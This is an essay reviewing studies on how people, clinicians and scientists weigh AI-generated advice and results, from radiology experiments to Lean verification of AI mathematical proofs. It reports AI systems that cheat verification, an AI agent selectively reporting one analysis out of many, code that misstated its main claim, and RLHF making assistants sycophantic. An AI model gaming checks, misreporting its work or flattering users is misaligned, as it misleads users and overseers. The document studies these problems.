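The evidence for general doubt is fairly strong, especially for images, but the evidence for selective dismissal is thin and depends on the kind of material. When a label identifies an AI as the source, people show little sign of discounting unwelcome content more than welcome content. In Wischnewski and Krämer's study, an algorithm label instead lowered ratings of agreeable articles and left ratings of disagreeable ones unchanged. Selective dismissal has better support from studies of authentic photographs, where people have to decide for themselves whether an AI was involved. Kunda's account would predict this difference, because people have more room to reach the answer they prefer when the origin is uncertain. No experiment here separates that explanation from honest differences in what people expected to see.

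General doubt can still favour existing beliefs. In the earlier model of a source that is either reliable or guessing, suppose the possibility of AI fakes lowers everyone's trust in the source from 80% to 60%, which reduces the likelihood ratio of its reports from 9 to 4. After a report that supports a claim, a reader who initially gives the claim a 10% probability now reaches only 31% instead of 50%, while a reader who starts at 90% still reaches 97% instead of 99%. The same loss of trust lowers the first reader's final belief by 19 percentage points and the second reader's by less than 2.

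## What people and clinicians do when an AI contradicts their own judgment

Political experiments can show that people rate unwelcome evidence lower, but they seldom show whether people doubt it too much, because many political questions have no agreed answer. Tasks such as judging someone's age or reading a medical scan have a right answer, or at least a good substitute for one. If researchers record people's judgments on these tasks before and after an AI disagrees with them, they can count how often people were wrong to doubt the AI and how often they were wrong to trust it.

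### Guessing ages from photographs

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used a task whose answer hardly anyone could care about. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the hidden process behind the AI's advice.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked them to indicate on a slider how likely it was that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. Bonus payments gave them a reason to be honest both times. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

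The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, and their final answers 66% of the time. Most of them would therefore have done better by following the AI, but participants left 79% of their answers unchanged.

When participants did change their answers, they made the largest changes to those they had seemed sure of. The table compares their average answers with what Bayes' rule would give. The Bayesian figures are based on the AI's actual record. It displayed "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. The calculation also assumes that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's.

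| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Average belief afterwards | Belief under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

Under Bayes' rule, people who are nearly certain should barely move and people who are unsure should move a long way, but the participants did the opposite. Kovach and colleagues tried a looser version of the rule that lets people overweight or underweight the advice and their own first belief, and lean towards one answer. It still captured only 42% of the predictable variation in the answers, because multiplying odds very close to zero by any moderate number leaves them close to zero.

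A much simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people read "More likely Over 21" as a probability of at least 50%. Someone whose answer is already above 50% doesn't change it, and anyone else moves part of the way to 50%. With the weight that Kovach and colleagues estimated, a person who starts at 2.5% ends at about 29%, close to the actual average. The looser Bayesian model described about a third of participants better.

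The simple rule also explains why people in this experiment underused evidence that agreed with them. Answers that started above about 62% hardly changed on average after the advice "Over 21", and neither did answers that started below about 31% after "Under 21". A Bayesian who started at 70% and heard the AI agree should have risen to about 87%.

The scale explains only part of the pattern. Someone who starts at 2.5% has more room to rise than someone who starts at 45% (97.5 points compared with 55), but the first person also moved through a larger share of that room, about 30% compared with about 15%.

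Overconfidence may be another part of the explanation. Answering 50% every time gives an average squared error of 0.25. The typical participant's first answers did slightly worse, at 0.267, so many people who gave answers near 0% or 100% had no good reason to be so sure. When the AI contradicted them, a large change may have been a sensible correction, even though it would have been too large for someone who had good grounds for answering 2.5%.

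Confidence in one answer also differs from confidence in one's own ability. In a survey at the end, participants who reported more confidence in their first answers had given the AI less weight, and those who thought the AI was more accurate had given it more. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they used it.

### Doubting correct advice about faces and symptoms

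People in another experiment seemed more suspicious of an AI that contradicted them. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people in Germany to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. In one part, participants answered alone and then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, although nobody told the participants this.

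Participants switched to the AI's answer in 44% of the disagreements. Those who rejected wrong advice were more confident in their final answer than those who ended up wrong, but those who switched to a correct answer were not. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people are considerably sceptical of advice that contradicts a judgment they have already formed.

This does not mean participants were too skeptical. An AI that is right 92.5% of the time will be right less often when it contradicts a competent person, because the disagreements include most of its mistakes and leave out most of its easy successes. The percentages Kokje and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in about 64% of the disagreements. Participants accepted its advice in about 59% of the disagreements where it was right, but in only 16% of those where it was wrong. They ended up with the right answer in about 68%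 of all disagreements, slightly more often than if they had always accepted its advice. Their overall accuracy was 93.2%, marginally above the AI's.

Their doubt therefore made them miss some correct answers and keep slightly more. Sharing the AI's mistakes was a bigger problem than following its bad advice. In about a quarter of the cases that the AI got wrong, participants had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted them to think again. These shared mistakes made up 1.9% of all decisions, compared with 0.9% in which participants abandoned a correct answer because of the AI.

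The rate of switching was similar when people judged medical symptoms. In *What's the Difference?*, 81 people each read eight short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded recommendation, presented as coming from an AI, that agreed or disagreed with them. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time after disagreement and 1.2% of the time after agreement. They also took longer to decide after disagreement. Their confidence rose after agreement but hardly changed after disagreement, and whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no significant difference.

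The results do not establish the strong confirmation bias that the researchers describe. People whose choice has just received support have no reason to change it, so a large gap between 45.7% and 1.2% is to be expected. The researchers also counted none of the diagnoses as correct, so we can't tell whether people changed their minds too often or too rarely. The confidence ratings are hard to compare too, because people who switched were rating a different diagnosis the second time. The experiment does show that many people with no medical training will drop a diagnosis after two or three sentences of contrary advice.

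### Experts who gain little from a good AI

Doctors have more knowledge to weigh against an AI's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

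The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Clinical history did make the radiologists more accurate.

More information should never make a perfect Bayesian less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own readings badly. Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together fit the data best. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, an error called automation neglect. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

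Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before an X-ray, and the X-ray shows a shadow that is nine times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The radiologist should raise the estimate to 50%. If an AI then flags pneumonia based only on the same shadow, its flag adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who counts the flag as independent evidence of equal strength would go to 90%. One who makes the same mistake but distrusts the AI, and so gives its flag a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 9, would go to 75%, which is still much too high.

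The two errors have different consequences. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, automation neglect alone would waste some of the AI's value but still leave radiologists better off with its help. Its help can become harmful when they treat the AI as independent. The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

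A study of ear disease shows more directly how often doctors are wrong to overrule an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), Yi, Chae and colleagues had 13 clinicians at a Seoul hospital diagnose 100 images of eardrums, first alone and then three months later with an AI's diagnosis beside each image. The AI was 95% accurate on the main diagnosis, which had three options.

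The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They adopted the AI's diagnosis in 79.2% of these cases, and when they did, they were right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
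| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 16.7% |

The professors were the most accurate diagnosticians on their own, but they rejected the AI most often and ended up less accurate than the senior residents. Every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed the AI. There were only three professors, though, so one who rejected it unusually often could account for much of the difference.

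The three-month gap also makes rejections of the AI harder to interpret. On 33 occasions, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI also supported, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between readings. Some apparent rejections of the AI may have the same cause. The choice of images may also have made the AI look better than it is, because Yi and colleagues kept only those on which two experts agreed.

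Seniority does not reliably make clinicians harder to persuade. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Ten compared how often experts and non-experts act on AI advice. Five found that experts act on it less often, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow *incorrect* advice, which would make some of their resistance useful.

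Clinicians also seem to judge the AI itself by whether it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students a mock AI system that assessed patients and recommended how urgently to treat them. Participants trusted a recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical when it did not match.

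Some of this resistance is reasonable, because a clinician with good grounds for a diagnosis should trust an AI less after it contradicts that diagnosis. But the resistance is justified only to the extent that the clinician's first diagnosis deserves confidence. In the ear study, even the professors' first diagnoses were wrong more than one time in five.

### Clinicians who follow a wrong AI

Some evidence so far suggests that clinicians should listen to AI more, but other experiments suggest they should listen to it less. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray study, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to an AI and sometimes discount its valid findings.

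*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found evidence of automation bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

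These drops in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against cases in which the AI was right, not against radiologists working alone. Even so, when the AI gave a wrong rating, very experienced readers were also wrong more than half the time, although they resisted bad suggestions much better than beginners did.

Computer assistance can also harm the best mammogram readers most. Roy and colleagues cite an older study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

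Rates are lower when researchers count only the correct judgments that an AI overturns. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, and an earlier review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first one.

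When they had little time, the experts relied on the AI more. The errors they made by accepting its mistakes were larger, though not more frequent. Experts with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less.

The same group's *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examined what happens when the AI makes the same mistake as an expert. The experts tended to align with such advice, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. This is worse than the shared mistakes in the face-matching experiment, where people received no warning, because here the AI's agreement gave the experts an apparent reason to keep a wrong estimate. Time pressure seemed to weaken the effect, perhaps because it leaves people less time to notice that the AI agrees with them.

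Automation neglect and automation bias can occur in the same decision. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 55% chance that a patient has a fracture and reports one whenever the chance is above 50%. The AI wrongly predicts no fracture, and given its record the radiologist should lower that estimate to 20%. The radiologist gives the advice too little weight and lowers the estimate only to 45%, but this is still enough to turn a correct report into an incorrect one. The decision would count as automation neglect in a study that measures beliefs and as automation bias in a study that counts reversed decisions.

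The timing of the advice probably matters too. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists saw the AI's rating as they read the mammogram, so they had no earlier answer to defend. Kokje and colleagues found that people who saw correct advice alongside the photographs agreed with it more often than people who saw it only after giving an answer that contradicted it. Other differences, such as task difficulty and the AI's error rate, could also explain why some experiments find too much trust and others too little.

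### Reasons for overruling an AI

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to study radiologists in their ordinary work. The records cover 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites of one American health system. An AI checked each scan and moved those with a suspected clot to the top of the radiologist's queue with an orange alert.

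Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot, but only 84% of the time when it flagged one. The gap could reflect a reluctance to accept bad news, but there are more ordinary explanations, and the records do not show what radiologists would have concluded without the AI or, for most scans, an independently established correct answer.

One explanation is that most patients who have the scan do not have a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that AI programs of this kind detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. Suppose that 100 patients in 1,000 have a clot. The AI will flag 88 of them, along with 126 patients who have no clot, so most of its flags will be wrong. It will clear the other 786 patients, 12 of whom have a clot. A radiologist who never made a mistake would reject 59% of the flags and less than 2% of the all-clears.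 The hospital's system was probably more accurate, or clots were more common, since radiologists accepted most of its flags. But when a condition is fairly rare, a good radiologist will usually reject a larger share of flags than of all-clears.

People often give too little weight to how common something is, a bias called base-rate neglect, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) discusses. Clinicians with this bias would accept too many AI flags for rare conditions, because they would overlook how many healthy patients the AI could have flagged by mistake.

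Radiologists must also consider what each error would cost. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a doctor should report a condition if

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}>\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed case}}$$

If missing a clot is nine times as bad as treating a patient who does not have one, a radiologist should report a clot whenever its probability is above 10%. A radiologist who thinks the AI's flag has only a 20% chance of being right should still follow it. A clinician's decision to follow or override an AI does not prove whether they think it is probably right.

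More than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, so radiologists have good reason to avoid missing one. That should make them more willing to accept a flag and to overrule an all-clear, but the 84% and 97% show the opposite. Fear of missing a clot cannot explain the gap, although it may explain some of the clots that radiologists reported and the AI did not. Some of the patients with these clots had another scan within 30 days, and on 54% of the new scans both the radiologist and the AI found no clot. Some of the reported clots may have dissolved with treatment, and others may never have existed.

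The rarity of clots cannot easily explain why radiologists' rejections of the AI's flags fell so quickly either, from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether radiologists learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them so carefully. If rejections fell mainly for correct flags, the early doubt was automation neglect, and experience corrected it. If they fell just as much for incorrect flags, radiologists wrongly rejected fewer correct flags but wrongly accepted more incorrect ones.

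Radiologists also differed widely, even after years of use. Some rejected half of the AI's flags, and others accepted nearly all of them. Those who moved their cursor over alerts least often and those who did so most often both agreed with 81% of flags, compared with 91% for those in between. Disagreement can apparently come either from paying little attention to the AI or from examining its alerts closely.

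Overconfidence can lead clinicians to reject good advice even when they don't want a particular answer. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse with the AI's help when they were confident, and the junior residents in the ear study kept their own view in dozens of cases, though they were right in only one in six of them. Overconfidence should make a clinician resist good and bad news alike. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision making) uses "rejection bias" to mean dismissing AI recommendations without due consideration because they contradict a clinician's intuition. The term describes the behaviour well, but the behaviour could come from overconfidence as easily as from wanting a particular answer.

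Clinicians may still be motivated to reject an AI's advice because they dislike admitting a mistake or feel that the AI threatens their standing. Either motive would fit the greater skepticism that Bashkirova and Krpan found among self-described experts. But people who claim more expertise are also likely to be more confident in their first diagnosis, so the finding doesn't show whether pride or confidence caused the skepticism. None of these clinical studies randomly varied what clinicians wanted to be true, as Dawson and colleagues did with their card puzzle. The age-guessing experiment also shows that people can make poor use of an accurate AI when only a small bonus is at stake.

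The same difficulty arises with public officials, who may use algorithms to make decisions about other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. None of the three experiments found that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants who were more persuaded by advice that fitted a stereotype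 may have wanted it to be true, or may have found it more plausible.

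## How scientists and mathematicians judge results produced by AI

Scientists who review a paper should judge it mainly by its methods, but its conclusion could also affect their verdict, and so could knowing that an AI did the work. Psychologists began testing the effect of the conclusion in the 1970s.

### The same methods with different results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal. It described an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it. Behaviourists often recommended rewards and mostly denied that this happens. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but the results favoured rewards in some copies, counted against them in others, and were left out of the rest.

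Mahoney received 67 reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results favoured rewards, 2.4 when they did not, and 3.4 when no results were shown. Reviewers rated the topic about equally relevant whichever results they saw, so the results did not affect every rating.

A typing mistake in Mahoney's manuscript let him test how carefully reviewers checked it. The methods section said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 reviewers who read the unwelcome results pointed this out, compared with three of the 12 who read the welcome ones. As in Dawson and colleagues' card puzzle, people who disliked the conclusion checked it better. The groups of reviewers were small, though, and Mahoney inferred their views from the journal they worked for.

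A larger experiment also found that a paper's results affect how reviewers judge its methods. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive. The reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and scored its methods lower. They may have found that result less interesting, so the experiment does not show that they were defending their own beliefs.

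A study's political conclusions can similarly affect how researchers judge it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe an experiment in which left-leaning psychologists ranked a manuscript higher when it found that student activists had better, rather than worse, well-being than other students. In another, Norwegian researchers rated a study's design more highly when its randomly assigned conclusion had left-liberal implications.

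Jonathan Koehler found the same pattern in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). Scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception rated research reports as better when the reports agreed with their own views. The gap was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Koehler argued that Bayesian reasoning might justify this pattern, but he also gave reasons for scientists not to judge evidence this way.

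Under the model of a reliable or unreliable source, a surprising result suggests a mistake that the reader cannot see, such as a faulty instrument, so it can reasonably lower the reader's general opinion of the study. It is much weaker evidence about whether a procedure described on the page is adequate, because the reader can examine the description directly.

A journal that relied on Mahoney's reviewers would have been more likely to publish the paper whose results they welcomed, with its mistake uncorrected, even though the reviewers could also defend checking a surprising paper more carefully as a sensible use of their time.

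### Political views and researchers' own analyses

Borjas and Breznau mainly studied how researchers produce results. They used an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Miao and colleagues later gave their AI agents much the same question.

The teams fitted 1,253 statistical models. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% showed a statistically significant negative effect of immigration on support, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for differences such as the researchers' disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found that five research design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the average gap between the two sides. Other participants, who scored each design without seeing its results, gave the highest average scores to teams with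 moderate views.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl argue that the finding depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

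The evidence would be limited even without that dispute. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and nobody assigned the researchers their views, so something else about them could explain the difference. Miao and colleagues did assign beliefs to their agents, so the evidence that a stated belief can change an AI agent's analysis is stronger than the evidence that political views change scientists' analyses.

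### Testing whether an AI label changes a review

The trained readers who judged Miao and colleagues' analyses did not know that an AI had produced them, so their verdicts cannot show how they would have reacted if they had known.

Mahoney's design could be extended to test this. Researchers would first ask reviewers what they believed about rewards. They would then tell half of them that an AI agent had done the study and the other half that a person had, and vary whether the results favoured rewards. As with other AI-generated evidence, the experiment would show that reviewers were using AI origin selectively only if attributing the study to AI lowered their ratings more for unwelcome results than for welcome ones.

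There is little sign that people selectively dismiss public messages labelled as AI-generated, but reviewers might react differently because a research paper gives them more to criticise. They might also have a good reason to care about the label, since an AI agent can run many analyses with little effort and report only one. If there is no real effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. The figure would be lower for analyses of the same data, which are not independent, but a reviewer should still ask how many the agent tried, whether or not the result is welcome.

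### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics is different because a computer can check much of what a reviewer would otherwise have to judge. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check the same work repeatedly by hand.

A proof written for people skips steps that an expert can fill in. In Lean, the author has to supply those steps or use tools that generate them. A core program called the kernel then uses fixed rules of logic to check that each step follows from definitions, axioms and theorems already proved. It rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel applies the same rules whether the theorem is expected or surprising, and whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

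On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. None of the three came with Lean code. If the proofs had been formalized, the kernel would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign.

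### What people still have to check

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, argues that such code is valuable evidence, but only after people have made some further checks. The post responds to two opposite views. Some people assume that any paper with Lean code must be correct, while others say the code is worth little because Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness and AI systems look for ways to cheat.

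The most important check is whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. But the code refers to natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would reject any attempted proof.

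A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, it is true that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2. Similarly, if someone's definitions accidentally described nothing, Lean would correctly accept a proof of a worthless theorem.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully.

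Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. That makes sense if mathematicians already believe the classification, because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. But the judgment then depends again on what mathematicians expect. A proof is less reassuring when the theorem is surprising, since the proof could mean that the theorem is true or that someone has stated it wrongly.

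People must also check that the code covers the paper's main claim. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that the code did. In one paper, the claimed result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary.

OpenAI's work on four-dimensional spheres in December 2026 shows a similar difference in scope. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false if even one space has the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted OpenAI's proof that one such space exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

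### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, provided a much larger test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after four checks:

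1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, some from third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

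The first check was possible because mathematicians had published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before the proof existed, so nobody could adjust it to make Alpöge's proof succeed or fail. The other checks addressed the worries about bugs and cheating. Assuming standard set theory, two of the checkers are formally proven never to accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

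Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists checks run with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company whose AI helped produce the proof. The checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can rerun, so the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's opinion, which would be worrying given that connection.

Likelihood ratios show why readers' prior expectations matter so little once a proof has passed these checks. Suppose one reader thinks a proof has a 1% chance of being valid, and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If a source that is right 80% of the time reports that the proof is valid, they should move to about 4% and 97%. Now suppose the proof passes a set of checks that always accepts a valid proof and accepts an invalid one only once in a million times. Passing is a million times more likely if the proof is valid than if it isn't, so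 the first reader should move to 99.99% and the second even closer to certainty.

This works only if someone has checked the formal statement. Suppose that the readers have seen some Lean code but do not know exactly what it proves, and that 5% of papers with an invalid main result would still come with code that compiles. The likelihood ratio then falls to 20, so the doubtful reader should raise their confidence only to 17%, and the other reader should raise theirs to 99.4%.

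### How mathematicians reacted

Few people expected the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that forecasters had still put the date at 2035 a week earlier. When Alpöge announced the proof, strong doubt would have been reasonable even among people who had always thought the hypothesis was true. Faisal (2026), in *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*, reports that within a day of the announcement the mathematician Andrew Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero".

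Some mathematicians apply the same standard to their own results. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on fluid equations with Lean-verified proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that he held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it. He presumably wanted the fourth result to be true, but he held it to the same test as the others, unlike most people in the experiments on selective disbelief, who tested welcome evidence less strictly.

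Reactions to OpenAI's October release were more mixed, since much of it had not gone through these checks. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, describe responses ranging from excitement to frustration. They are generally optimistic about AI in mathematics, but worry that rushing to formalise everything would do lasting damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that even the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

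After the Riemann proof passed its checks, critics objected mainly that people could not understand it. Alpöge had not released a readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says a written version would be about 60,000 pages long and reports that many mathematicians doubt that such proofs are useful. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it, and gain insight from it.

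Once Lean has verified an AI-generated proof, a critic who dislikes AI mathematics can no longer credibly say the proof is wrong, and might object instead that nobody can follow it. That would fit Kunda's view that people look for whatever support the evidence still leaves them. But the objection is also reasonable, since mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere. To show that critics were applying it selectively, we would need to know whether they would object as strongly to a human proof that nobody could follow.

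Mathematicians can welcome an AI proof when they understand it. After an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, experts worked through the argument. One of them called the proof's implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### Why most science has no equivalent

A formal proof contains everything needed to show that its theorem follows from the axioms, whereas readers of an empirical paper must trust that the researchers collected the data as described, that a survey question measured the right attitude, and that the statistical model suits the problem. No fixed set of rules settles these questions, so reviewers must use judgment, which their expectations can affect.

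Researchers can have the same data and still disagree about what it shows, as they did over Borjas and Breznau's results. Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers exactly, which is about as close as most social science comes to compiling a proof. But they disagreed with choices about how to code variables, construct the outcome and weight the estimates, and concluded that the data gave no robust evidence of ideological bias.

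Computers can still check parts of an empirical paper. A simple program could have shown all of Mahoney's reviewers, whichever results they were reading, that eight children do not divide evenly into groups of three, though it could not have determined whether the time children spend on a puzzle is a good measure of their interest in it.

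## How evaluators' expectations affect the checking of model outputs

Most of what a language model writes can't be checked by fixed rules, as a proof can be in Lean. Developers instead rely on evaluators, whose expectations can affect which outputs they pass. Some researchers worry that evaluators reject true outputs they find unwelcome and pass errors that please them. But evaluators who ignored their beliefs would also lose a useful defence against a model that argues well for something false.

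### From a verdict to a trained model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many developers use to train AI assistants. Evaluators compare responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, a second AI that scores responses, and then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly. The preference model scores responses in place of the evaluators on prompts they have never seen, so it can repeat their mistakes there.

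Training can turn evaluators' slight preference into a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and evaluators choose that one 55% of the time. A preference model that learns this exactly will score the agreeable response slightly higher. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring response will then keep the agreeable one every time. Real training is less extreme because other qualities also affect the score, and developers usually limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting point.

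*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how comparisons lead to a biased score and how training on it makes an assistant more agreeable. It notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational, so researchers could not tell how much of the problem came from the score and how much from the training method. It proposes a correction that stops agreement from rising during training while otherwise changing the result as little as possible.

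Developers also use evaluators' verdicts to decide whether to release a finished model. They don't train it on these verdicts, but a single mistaken verdict can affect everyone who uses the model.

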